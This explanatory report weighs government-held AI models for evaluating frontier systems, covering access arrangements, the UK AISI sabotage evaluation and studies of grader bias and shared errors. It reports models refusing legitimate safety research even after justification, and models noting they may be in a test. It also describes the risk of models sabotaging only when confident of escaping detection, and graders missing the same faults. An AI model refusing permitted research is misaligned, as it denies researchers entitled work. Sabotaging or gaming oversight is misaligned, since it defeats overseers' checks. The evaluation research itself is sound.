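# Government-held AI models for independent evaluation of frontier systems

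## What is a government-held evaluation model, and who has proposed one?

A government-held evaluation model is an AI model that a state body runs on machines it controls and uses to help test other AI systems, on terms that prevent any company from withdrawing or altering it. Private companies build nearly all frontier systems, the most capable AI systems at any given time, and governments want to know what those systems can do before the public or an adversary finds out. Several states have set up public testing bodies since 2023, including the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and a US Commerce Department centre that began as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in 2025 and became CAISSI in 2026. These bodies depend on developers, who decide how much of their systems the testers may see and also supply much of the AI that writes the test questions, runs the tests and marks the answers.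 A government with its own model would no longer have to borrow that testing AI, but the model alone would not give it more access to the systems being tested.

### What an evaluation consists of

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) treats an evaluation as an empirical test of what an AI system can do, how safely it behaves and what risks follow. Its examples of methods are red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour; benchmarking, in which a system works through a fixed set of tasks for a score; and risk assessment for a particular field, such as medicine. The paper defines the infrastructure for a test broadly, to include chips, access to the model, datasets, the software that runs and scores the tasks, and the money and agreements that keep all of these available.

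In a February 2025 exercise, Singapore's AI safety institute tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, for harmful answers in ten languages, using more than 6,000 translated prompts. Another AI model, the examining model, scored the answers, and human annotators checked the scores. Evaluators also use examining models to write questions, play a customer or a colleague in a simulated task, and read transcripts that are too long for a person.

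The choice of examining model can affect the result. Adan and colleagues report that the automated scorer in Singapore's exercise disagreed with human reviewers more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages, and 18.9% of the time in Japanese. In a July 2025 exercise on AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, scorers disagreed with humans 15% to 41% of the time, depending on which model did the scoring.

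Control of a model depends largely on who holds its weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that it learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model, retrain it and study its internal activity. Everyone else has to send text to the company's interface and read the replies, which evaluators call black-box access. White-box access means that evaluators can also see the weights and internal activity. Following earlier research on audits, Adan and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough to test many safety properties rigorously, though how much this matters depends on the property. A tester usually wants less from a model used to examine others, only that it will still run next month and will not have changed.

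### Four arrangements, from least to most state control

A government body can get access to a capable model in four ways. They differ in who can withdraw the model, who can change it and who can monitor what the testers do with it.

| Arrangement | Who can withdraw it | Who can alter it | Who can observe its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's interface | The company | The company | The company, whose servers receive every prompt |
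| Company's weights on state machines | The company, if the contract allows; it can also withhold later versions | The state, if the contract allows | The state, and the company so far as the contract gives it a role |
| Open-weight model on state machines | Nobody outside the state, once it has a copy | The state | The state |
| State-trained model on state machines | The state | The state | The state |

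**A company's interface.** The Uhura project of Masakhane, an African research community, had access on the terms outsiders usually get. The team translated two English benchmarks into six African languages and ran OpenAI and Anthropic models on them through the companies' online services. OpenAI gave free credits and employed several of the co-authors, and either company could have ended the access. Adan and colleagues reviewed the published terms of the access programmes that such projects relied on. They found none that offered long-term access with automatic renewal, and no commercial programme that disclosed its rules on what researchers may publish.

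Companies sometimes cut customers off. By its own account, Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to end the use of its model Claude by firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Those customers were not testing bodies, so the case shows little more than that a company can end access. Delayed access can do as much damage as withdrawn access. After Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model that marked a jump in cyber capability, access across US federal agencies was uneven. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reported that the agency responsible for defending the country's critical infrastructure against cyber attack still had no access weeks later. Whoever was responsible for the delay, an agency without the model's weights had to wait for access.

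Test questions sent through a developer's interface also pass through its servers, where the developer could see them, keep them and train its next model on them.

One documented case of a company's weights running on government computers is at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear-weapons laboratory in New Mexico. In January 2025 the laboratory announced that it would install OpenAI's latest reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer and move the machine to a classified network (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). In August it reported that OpenAI's o3 was running on Venado, which has 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips and which Los Alamos shares with its sister laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). According to a press account that Teun van der Weij quotes, an OpenAI representative arrived with armed security, carrying the weights in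 locked metal briefcases.

The stated purpose was national-security science, such as studying how plutonium ages. It did not include testing AI systems, although Los Alamos had previously worked with OpenAI to assess an earlier model, o1. In its description of the partnership, OpenAI also promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" in the nuclear-security work, and AI safety advice from its researchers with security clearances. An evaluator would want to know whether laboratory staff may retrain o3 or study its internal activity, but the laboratory did not say in either notice.

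In 2026, a court case raised the question of how much control a company keeps over a model after handing it over. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant to protect national-security systems from foreign sabotage, after a dispute over Anthropic's refusal to allow Claude's use in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Newsday (2026) reported that Anthropic told a federal appeals court in an April filing that it cannot manipulate Claude inside the military's classified networks. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company said it has no visibility, technical control or "kill switch" after deployment, and that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them. These are claims by a party to the case, and the Pentagon contends that Anthropic is interfering in how the military uses the technology. If Anthropic's technical claim is right, a hosted copy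 on an isolated network is close to a government-held model for as long as the government is allowed to keep it, but the government would still depend on the company for later versions. The Pentagon had already cancelled a $200 million contract with Anthropic over the dispute, and a testing body that lost its supplier this way would at best keep an ageing copy.

**An open-weight model on government computers.** Some developers publish their models' weights, and a government that has downloaded them can keep using them without anyone's permission. It can retrain the model, keep a fixed version so that last year's test can be repeated in exactly the same way, and keep its test questions private. Testing institutes already have practice in running such models, though mostly as the models being tested. In a November 2024 pilot, for example, the US, UK and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's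 open-weight Llama-3.1 405B on three benchmarks. The developer still chose the training data and still decides whether to publish a successor. If the government runs the model on a rented cloud, the cloud company can cut off access, even though the AI developer cannot.

With a **state-trained model**, the state also chooses the data and the training method, so it need not trust anyone else's account of either. Relying on someone else's hardware can again limit its independence. Lelapa AI, a South African company, trained its own small language model, InkubaLM, and kept ownership of it. But it used eight Nvidia processors through free credits from Microsoft. Microsoft could have withdrawn those credits, so Adan and colleagues judge that Lelapa had only partial authority over its infrastructure.

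### Authority over the test and authority over the machines

That coding of Lelapa comes from a framework that Adan and colleagues built to find out who can evaluate AI independently. They set three conditions for independence. Evaluators must be able to use their own judgement on methods and results, and publish, without undue influence from the developer or infrastructure provider. They must be able to run and repeat the tests. Their institution must also last long enough to continue testing. Meeting one condition does not guarantee the others, since a team that is free to publish may still lose access to its computers.

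The framework separates two kinds of power. *Design authority* is the power to decide what a test covers and how to judge the answers. A body with full design authority sets the rules, including what counts as a harm and which automated scorer to use, while a body with less contributes tasks, data or languages under someone else's rules. *Infrastructure authority* is control over compute, data, funding and access to models. It depends on whether a provider could withdraw these resources at its own discretion during the funded period. A philanthropic grant therefore counts as the evaluator's own, while a company's free credits count as partial control at most.

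An examining model involves both design authority and infrastructure authority. An institute exercises design authority when it picks a company's model as its grader, but it has no infrastructure authority over that grader if the company can retire or update the model as it pleases. A government-held model remedies the lack of infrastructure authority, but it would not help a body that lacked the standing or the expertise to set the rules of a test.

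Adan and colleagues applied the framework to twelve African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025, chosen from more than 200 candidate sources. Three researchers coded each case from public documents and settled their disagreements by discussion. The cases fell into three groups:

- In four projects, outsiders held the infrastructure and all or part of the design, and African participants contributed data, annotation or some of the tasks ("extractive collaboration").
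- In five, Africans led the design but had no infrastructure of their own for the work ("dependent innovation"). Two of these were critiques or reviews that ran no models at all.
- In three, Africans led the design and held all or some of the infrastructure, within tight limits of money or labour ("constrained independence").

Projects with design authority alone reached partial independence at most. Only two projects reached a high level of independence, and both had both kinds of authority. In one, Sunbird AI in Uganda used processors paid for by a Hewlett Foundation grant to study how much recorded speech a speech-recognition system needs. In the other, SAfriSenti, a group of South African universities analysed the sentiment of tweets with its own computers and some paid cloud time.

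Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the link with infrastructure follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat tests, and that twelve cases can show a pattern but are too few for statistical conclusions. Sunbird's study was also small. It took about 20 hours of processor time, and a small team can own everything it needs for a job of that size. A state body that tests frontier systems has far higher costs and needs access to models that their owners do not publish. In one of the extractive cases, a Barcelona team used a single consumer-grade graphics card to test a model for reading fetal ultrasound on scans from hospitals in five African countries. The price of hardware cannot explain why those hospitals had no documented part in the design or analysis.

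Adan and colleagues checked whether the pattern was limited to poorer countries by studying the international network of AI safety institutes, most of whose ten members are in rich countries. The network has published three joint tests: the November 2024 pilot, the February 2025 multilingual and cybersecurity exercise, and the July 2025 exercise on agents. The researchers coded 29 records, one for each institute in each exercise.

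The institutes that led each of the three exercises also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Singapore and the UK did so every time. Australia ran its own tests in both of the later exercises. The EU AI Office ran cybersecurity tests in July 2025 that others had designed, which none of the African projects did. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise. This is more notable for Kenya, the only one of the four institutes that contributed substantially to the design without leading that ran no models. Its institute wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the agent exercise, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and scored them with its own tools. The automated scorers were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

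National income does not explain the division, since Canada is rich. It is unclear from the published reports whether Canada and Kenya wanted to run models and could not, or agreed to specialise in something else. The reports may also omit work that junior partners did. They do show that a state institute can write a good test and still need another institute to run it. In the first two exercises, the leads were helped by the fact that Meta, Mistral and Google had published the weights of the models used. Institutes cannot count on having access to the weights of a closed frontier system.

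### What the proposals have asked for

Proposals for stronger public testing go back at least to 2021, before most governments had anyone to do it. The proposals below call for information, staff, money, computing hardware, access or new research, but none explicitly calls for a government-held evaluation model. The Tony Blair Institute's plan for a laboratory comes closest, though the institute wanted models for a different reason.

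In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark, then at Anthropic, made an early and influential case for public capacity to measure AI. They argued that AI kept surprising governments because they had no regular supply of data about it, and that governments should measure it the way they measure inflation or traffic. They proposed testing deployed systems for bias and robustness, tracking research through publications and benchmarks, and following how mature the technology is in fields of special concern. They modeled this testing on a 2019 study in which the US standards agency NIST evaluated more than a hundred face-recognition systems.

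They wanted much of this work done inside government to serve policy, build up skilled officials and reduce dependence on third parties. They predicted that if the state stayed out, companies would fund measurement schemes that suited their own commercial interests. In a footnote they disclaimed any access to company information beyond what an ordinary customer gets. The "core infrastructure" they wanted to keep in public hands consisted of datasets, search tools and indexes, and included no AI model. Leaving out a model was reasonable for tests with fixed answers, such as labelling a photograph, which need no second AI to mark them. It is less suited to tests of agents and open-ended conversation, where a model now does much of the marking.

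*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might keep the ability to restrain advanced AI, calls for requiring companies to report AI capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, and for protecting whistleblowers. It also acknowledges that benchmarks often miss important capabilities, so officials would have trouble judging the level of risk from a reported score. A government could receive these reports without holding a model of its own.

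In August 2026, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) published 23 recommendations through the Institute for Progress in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* They were responding to a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the means to "pace" the automation of AI research. Several of the recommendations concern the government's own capabilities. They recommend that Congress give CAISI at least $84 million a year and empower it to advise senior officials directly. They also propose that CAISI and industry lead a consortium to set up hardware testbeds for government, companies and non-profits. They say intelligence agencies should collect more on foreign AI development, and that defence and intelligence agencies should agree on guidelines for protecting model weights from theft and test them in a government facility.

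None of the 23 is a recommendation that the government hold or train a model. The guidelines on weight security come closest, because a government that has learned to guard weights in its own building has met one requirement for keeping a model there. But the Institute for Progress presents them as part of a group of measures for extending the US lead in AI.

Adan and colleagues recommend dedicated compute, multi-year funding and direct access to models for every institute that takes part in a joint test. They ask for "evaluator-controlled compute and model access" instead of credits that run out. An institute with its own open-weight grader would be consistent with the aim of this recommendation, but they do not specifically recommend that institutes own the model that does the examining.

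**National models for other purposes.** Some governments have already funded models for reasons other than testing. *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025), a University of Cambridge policy brief on the UK's options, notes that several countries have invested in "sovereign models" to build up domestic innovation or to reflect a national language, culture or set of values. This spending responds to a worry similar to the evaluators' own, that the foreign owner of a system a country relies on can withdraw or modify it remotely and at once. The brief lists testing frontier models as a security objective, to be met by investing in AISI, but discusses national models separately, under economic competitiveness. It also treats building foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products are built on, as one option to weigh against other layers of the industry in which a country might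 have an advantage.

The Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank, proposed in 2023 that the UK create a national laboratory with the working name Sentinel. It would test, understand and control advanced AI, and within five years grow into the "brain" of an international regulator. The institute argued that nobody yet knew how to regulate such systems, so regulation and research would have to happen in the same place. Sentinel would work out the right tests and keep some of them secret so that developers could not train future models to pass them.

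The think tank set conditions that it called red lines. The laboratory, Sentinel, would need enough money to work at the cutting edge, because the think tank thought a laboratory too poor to matter globally would be worse than none. For comparison, the proposal cited a budget of about £1 billion a year, most of it probably for salaries and computing, at DeepMind, the London AI company, before it merged with another Google unit. Sentinel would also need the legal freedoms of ARIA, the UK's agency for high-risk research, so that it could recruit top technical people and make deals with companies quickly. It would need a technical leader, perhaps the head of a frontier company, and security tight enough to contain dangerous systems and stop dangerous models from leaking to hostile states.

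That last condition makes sense only if Sentinel expected to have models on its premises, and it was to get them in two ways. Companies would hand over the code and other details of their systems for inspection, under a pledge at first and perhaps later under a law. The laboratory would also design its own models. It was to study the frontier but advance capabilities only if safety improved too. Its designs would explore alternatives to large language models, where the think tank feared private investment had become too concentrated. The think tank hoped for systems that people could interpret and that might, at a larger scale, match the companies' products more safely. The proposal did not include using these models to question and grade other developers' systems, though a laboratory with a budget like DeepMind's could presumably have done so.

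## Whose AI do evaluators use today, and does that bias the results?

The UK's AISI has tested Anthropic's models using an Anthropic model as the examiner. In one published study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 examined four models, including itself and two other Claude models.

This arrangement can go wrong in two separate ways. First, the supplier controls the examining model, so it can read the test, change the model or withdraw it. Second, the examining model may share blind spots with the model it is testing, or with a second model used to check it, so both miss the same faults. A government that ran its own examining model would avoid the supplier's control, but shared blind spots would still be a concern because models from different developers make many of the same mistakes.

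### One evaluation from start to finish

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model would sabotage safety research if an AI company used it as a research assistant. Running such a test by hand is slow, because a person has to write a task, pose as the researcher who sets it, make up the contents of every file the model opens, and read everything the model does. AISI therefore gave most of this work to other models, using a tool called Petri. Anthropic released Petri as free software in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

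The test went as follows:

1. The researchers built each scenario from four ingredients: the aim of the research, the task, whether the research would change the model under test or some other model, and whether a user was present. One aim was to make a model less inclined to preserve itself, and one task was to write training data.
2. Sonnet 4.5 received the description and acted out everything around the model under test. It wrote the user's messages, and it made up the result each time the model under test used a software tool.
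3. If the model under test refused, or remarked that this looked like a test, Sonnet 4.5 could wind the conversation back and try another approach. One scenario could therefore have several branches.
4. A grading model read the transcripts, with notes on what good work and sabotage would look like in that scenario. The paper does not name this model. A model also searched the transcripts for remarks about being tested.
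5. People read some of the transcripts that the grader had flagged as sabotage.

The researchers extended Petri to imitate Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, as Anthropic's staff might use it. Without this extension, the examining model tended to invent suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake results. They chose Sonnet 4.5 as examiner because it did best in an informal comparison of candidates.

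The study tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, a shorter account from November 2025, covers only the three Claude models, so anyone who read it alone would think the study was entirely about Anthropic. The paper describes five sets of scenarios but doesn't give the total number of scenarios. Three sets concerned ordinary research, such as improving a model's mathematics, and two concerned safety research. The researchers designed the aims in the safety research sets to draw out unusual behaviour, after trying out Sonnet 4.5 and an earlier version of the Opus 4.5 preview.

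The grader flagged a small share of the transcripts. Every flagged transcript that people checked was a false alarm, usually because there was a reasonable explanation for the model's second-best approach to the task. Souly and colleagues therefore reported no sabotage by any of the four models. However, the Opus 4.5 preview and Sonnet 4.5 often refused the safety research outright. They also sometimes mentioned that they might be in a test. With reasoning switched on, the preview did so in 17.1% of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3%.

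The finding of no sabotage could still be wrong, because reading the flagged transcripts corrects the grader's false alarms but cannot reveal sabotage that the grader failed to flag. The researchers had no confirmed sabotage on which to tune the grader, so it was hard to tune, and nobody knows what share of real sabotage it would miss. Souly and colleagues add that a model might behave well in such tests and sabotage only when confident of escaping detection.

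The examiner, Sonnet 4.5, also affected the results in unintended ways. AISI had told it to look hard for misbehaviour, so in the ordinary research scenarios it sometimes made a harmless task sound worse. It turned one task about improving a model's mathematics into one about teaching models to solve students' homework for them, which some models then refused. When the researchers removed the instruction, Sonnet 4.5 refused less often as a model under test, but the Opus 4.5 preview refused slightly more often.

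Winding back the conversation causes a subtler problem. The examiner is looking for a branch in which the model under test does not suspect a test, but Souly and colleagues point out that it may instead settle on a branch in which the model is suspicious and the examiner fails to notice. They expect the effect to be small with current models, since the examiner does not search very hard. But the result still clearly depends on what one Claude model can notice about another.

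### What the supplier of an examining model can do

In AISI's test, the prompts to the examining model, Sonnet 4.5, described how an aligned model and a misaligned model would each act in every scenario. A developer that kept such prompts would have the grading criteria as well as the test scenarios. There is no sign that Anthropic did this.

The supplier decides which versions of a model stay available and what customers can see of them. In one comparison, AISI used the released version of Opus 4.5 because the preview had "availability issues". This probably did little harm, since the two versions gave very similar results on other measures. Anthropic was itself a customer when it rechecked 250 prompts with GPT-5 for its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*. It had first graded answers with Sonnet 4.5 by reading the probabilities that the model assigned to possible marks. An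 evaluator with the weights can always read these probabilities, but GPT-5's were not available to Anthropic, so it had to use the marks that GPT-5 wrote out and could not set the two graders to exactly the same threshold.

An AI model that evaluators borrow from a developer may also refuse the work. While preparing their study, Souly and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to help format some text describing the scenarios. It refused, on the grounds that it did not want to assist with research on deception or harmful capabilities. In another project, a researcher wanted to edit transcripts automatically so that models under test would report being in real use. Sonnet 4.5 agreed only after the researcher had written a page of questions and answers to justify the work, and the Opus 4.5 preview refused even then. The paper calls these refusals rare. Running the same model on government machines would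 not stop them, because they come from the model's weights. A government would need permission to retrain the model, or a model of its own.

Finally, the supplier can close an evaluator's account. Petri now comes from Meridian Labs and AISI's own red team. Many of its tests are meant to generate harmful requests, and Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* warns users that model providers may block accounts that generate too many of them.

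These sources record modest harm: two refusals, a substituted model and a grader with a missing feature. The argument for government ownership on these grounds depends mainly on what a supplier could do in a dispute, and the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows that such disputes happen.

### Do AI graders favour their own company's models?

Researchers have worried about biased AI graders for several years. In *Skewed Score*, a 2025 paper from AISI, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues warned that these graders had shown mixed reliability and might have systematic biases. They offered a statistical method for estimating a grader's biases and the test result together.

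One suspected bias is self-preference, a tendency of models to give their own answers higher marks than they deserve. It is hard to measure because a good model's answers may deserve high marks. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a model's marks for its own answers with independent "gold" judgments of the same answers and counts only the excess as bias.

*Play Favorites* (2025) also adjusted for quality, and found that the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers too highly. Two weaker Claude models showed almost no such bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low. The Claude and GPT graders also gave higher marks to other models from the same company, and this bias would matter when Sonnet 4.5 examines Opus 4.5. The Llama and Mistral graders did not favour other models from their own companies. Many of these effects were small, but they could still change a ranking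 in which all the models scored highly.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that much of the measured self-preference comes from uncertainty about which answer is right. When a model grading answers picks its own wrong answer over a right one, it may be favouring itself, or it may be unable to tell which is right. To separate the two, they replaced the grader's wrong answer with a different model's wrong answer to the same question. If the grader picks that answer as often as it picks its own, it is not favouring its own work.

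They applied this check to four earlier studies, using 16 models and nine datasets. About half of the earlier findings lost statistical significance, and 44% of the experiments showed no bias or a negative one. In a reading-comprehension test, for example, a small Llama model gave its own wrong answers a 33.5% chance of winning, but gave other models' wrong answers a higher chance. The paper says that uncertainty accounts for 89.6% of measured self-preference on average. Its abstract uses the same figure for the findings that survived the check, so the figure warrants some caution.

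The remaining bias was non-trivial in some models. Roytburg and colleagues tested six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen model on one set of open-ended questions. The three smallest showed no excess preference for their own inferior answers. The excess was 4.9 percentage points in the 7-billion-parameter model, 9.2 points at 14 billion and 11.9 points at 32 billion. These results cover only one model family and one dataset, but the increase with size is a concern because an evaluator would normally want to use a large model.

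None of these experiments tested whether a Claude examiner is lenient towards Claude models that sabotage research. They give reason to suspect that models somewhat favour others in their own family, though probably less than the early studies implied. They also suggest that an uncertain grader makes mistakes whoever wrote the answer, and changing the grader's owner would not prevent those mistakes.

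### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A grader can inflate another model's marks even if it has no bias towards that model. Without an answer key, it relies on its own answers, so it accepts a wrong answer that it would also have given. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by using the best model from each of several companies as the answer key for other models. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answers were incorrect.

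How often this happens depends on how often two models are wrong in the same way. Kim and colleagues looked at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, each question had three wrong options, so models that picked among them at random would agree a third of the time. The average pair agreed 60% of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the average was 42%, against 13% expected by chance.

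Two models' errors matched more often when the models came from the same company, had the same underlying design or were similar in size. More accurate models' errors also matched more often, even after the researchers allowed for those factors. The best models from different companies therefore tended to make the same mistakes.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, came to a similar conclusion by another method. They began with an existing measure of similarity that corrects for chance agreement. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will match on 82%. If they actually match on 91%, which is halfway from 82% to 100%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to count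 two different wrong answers as disagreement and to account for how confident each model is.

They then had nine models grade the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 hard questions, without an answer key. Models that were more similar to the grader got higher marks, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of that is fair, since accurate models resemble accurate graders. But when the researchers held accuracy constant, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the grader. In one example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67% of a large Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%.

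Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. They call this a risk for AI oversight, because people are likely to leave more of the checking to models as they improve. Similarity was associated with higher marks, but the study could not prove that it caused them, and the measure of similarity works only on questions with fixed options.

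### What shared mistakes cost an evaluator

Suppose two reviewers examine the same system, and each misses 10% of its faults. If their misses are unrelated, the second reviewer catches nine out of every ten faults the first missed, so the chance that both miss a given fault is 1%.

If two reviewers each miss a share p of the faults, and their misses have a correlation of r, the share that both miss is p² + r × p(1 − p). The correlation is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when both reviewers miss exactly the same faults. If each reviewer misses 10% of the faults and r is 0.5, both miss 5.5% of them, compared with 1% if their misses were unrelated.

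*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) provides a realistic value for r. Kohli had nine leading models from seven companies judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, for 1,000 items that 100 people had also labelled. Disagreeing with the majority of the people counted as an error. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39 across all pairs and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. The table shows the formula's results for these values.

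| Correlation between misses | Faults that both reviewers miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 90% |
| 0.16 (Kohli's least similar pair) | 2.4% | 76% |
| 0.39 (Kohli's average) | 4.5% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.60 (Kohli's most similar pair) | 6.4% | 36% |
| 1 (identical misses) | 10% | 0% |

This is only an illustration. Kohli's models made errors on about a third of the items, many of which were chosen because people disagreed about them, and judging pairs of sentences is very different from spotting sabotage. But a second model with the average correlation would catch about half of what the first one missed. That makes it a useful check, but a much weaker one than it appears.

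Adding more models to a panel helps little. The standard formula for the number of independent votes in a panel of k judges is k / (1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the average correlation between judges. Kohli's nine judges amount to 2.2 independent votes, and no panel with the same average correlation could exceed 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best single member. Independent judges with the same individual records would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if they had been independent.

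The same pattern appears in very different material. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The forecasting errors are distances from the right answer, so these correlations cannot be used in the formula for misses above.

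Kohli tested whether the models were simply failing on the same hard items. He sorted the items by how much people had disagreed about them and found that difficulty explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall, or 14% with a finer sorting. Some of the "errors" may also be faults in the human labels. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that ordinary language models and a different kind of AI judge went wrong in the same places. The possible causes it lists include shared training, unstated marking conventions and disagreement among the human raters, but its data were not enough to distinguish them. Where a human label is wrong, several models that agree with each other against it may all be right. The measured correlations are therefore probably somewhat too high, though nobody has shown by how much.

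### Would state ownership cure this?

Running its own examining model would solve most of the control problem for a government, but that model could still share mistakes with the systems it tests, because shared mistakes depend on how a model was developed rather than who owns it. The cheapest way to get a capable government model is to adapt a company's open weights, and adapted models stay similar to the originals. In the Stanford leaderboard data, Kim and colleagues found that two Llama models gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. One handled only text, and the other also read images and was apparently built from the text model's line. Models can also favour others from the same family. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which studied models that handle both images and text, found positive bias in nine of twelve pairings among models built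 on Qwen. LLaVA, an older model, tended to favour its own successors. A government that adapted Qwen and then used it to test a newer Qwen should expect some of this bias.

*Play Favorites* found no family bias in the Llama and Mistral graders, both from companies that publish weights. This is a more hopeful sign, but those were older models, and a grader can share a model's errors without favouring it.

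Training a model on another model's outputs may also pass on that model's mistakes. This is a common way to improve a model cheaply, and Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers partly to keep such copying from distorting their trend. Outsiders may not know it has happened. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, which were about 22% of all the questions. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A government that used one of these models to check the other would have had almost no check, and could have found this out only by comparing their answers.

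A government could train a model from scratch, so that it isn't derived from any known model. That would probably help a little, since models that share a developer or a design tend to make more of the same mistakes. But the models Goel and colleagues compared came from different developers, and their mistakes still became more alike as the models improved. Goel and colleagues say that making a model less similar to others without making it less capable is an open problem. Their preliminary analysis suggests that even a quite different architecture may not be enough.

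The most capable model is not always the best second reviewer, because a somewhat worse model may make different mistakes. Suppose the first reviewer misses 10% of faults and the second misses 20%, with a correlation of only 0.1. The general form of the formula then gives 0.02 + 0.12 × 0.1, so together they miss 3.2% of the faults, compared with 4.5% for two reviewers who each miss 10% and have Kohli's average correlation. This example does not show how much weaker an examiner can be before it stops being useful.

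A government with its own model could plant known faults in a system, record which ones its model and a company's model each miss, and calculate r for the task it cares about. It could then retrain its model on the faults that both missed. An institute could make the same measurements with borrowed models, but retraining would require weights it was allowed to change.

### Would a rival company's model do as well?

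Anthropic's model might grade Anthropic's models too leniently. The obvious remedy is to have OpenAI's model examine them, and to have Anthropic's model examine OpenAI's. This needs no government model and is already common practice. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tested models from several developers with two examiners, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, each of which ran 181 scenarios per model. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 then graded every transcript separately, which produced 1,086 scores for each model tested.

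Grading with a rival's model removes any bias toward the grader's own answers or model family, and a government model could do no better on that point. It can also expose disagreements about what a test measures. When Anthropic rechecked its political-bias grading with GPT-5, the results differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 had sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them was polite and neutral in tone but didn't address the request. Anthropic found this by reading the answers, so the second grader helped mainly by showing people where to look.

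Changing the supplier does less to reduce shared mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed more on their errors, but the difference was only about two percentage points on the Stanford leaderboard and seven on the other. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studied graders on several sets of human preferences, found that graders from different providers were about as correlated as graders from the same one. It also found cases in which the shared errors were concentrated in a small group of graders, so which rival model evaluators choose may matter more than whether they use a rival at all. A GPT model and a government model of similar quality are therefore probably about equally good at catching what a Claude examiner misses, unless the government can make its model err differently.

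Using a rival's model gives the government less control. Working with two suppliers leaves it less exposed if one cuts it off, but both companies then receive its test items, and either can still change its model or refuse the work. The rival also learns how the government examines its competitor, and probably how the government will later examine the rival's own models.

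## What has the UK institute's experience shown?

AISI borrows the models it uses to examine other systems. Companies also voluntarily lend it the systems it tests, often before release and sometimes with the safeguards switched off. This access has let AISI learn things about frontier systems that an ordinary customer could not. But in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US officials had tested them, and at least one important model had already reached the market without British testing.

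### What the government asked for in 2023

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said the new body's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Most testing of the strongest models took place inside the companies that built them, and nobody outside could verify the results. The paper argued that only a government could test for national-security risks, because such tests need very sensitive knowledge. The institute would test systems, do safety research and share what it learned. It would not regulate companies, declare any system safe or take responsibility for a decision to release one.

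Ministers acknowledged that this work would depend on access to frontier systems. They could offer the institute priority use of Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer at Bristol University, but they had only a pledge of access to the models. The companies had made that pledge to the institute's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, and ministers hoped to extend it.

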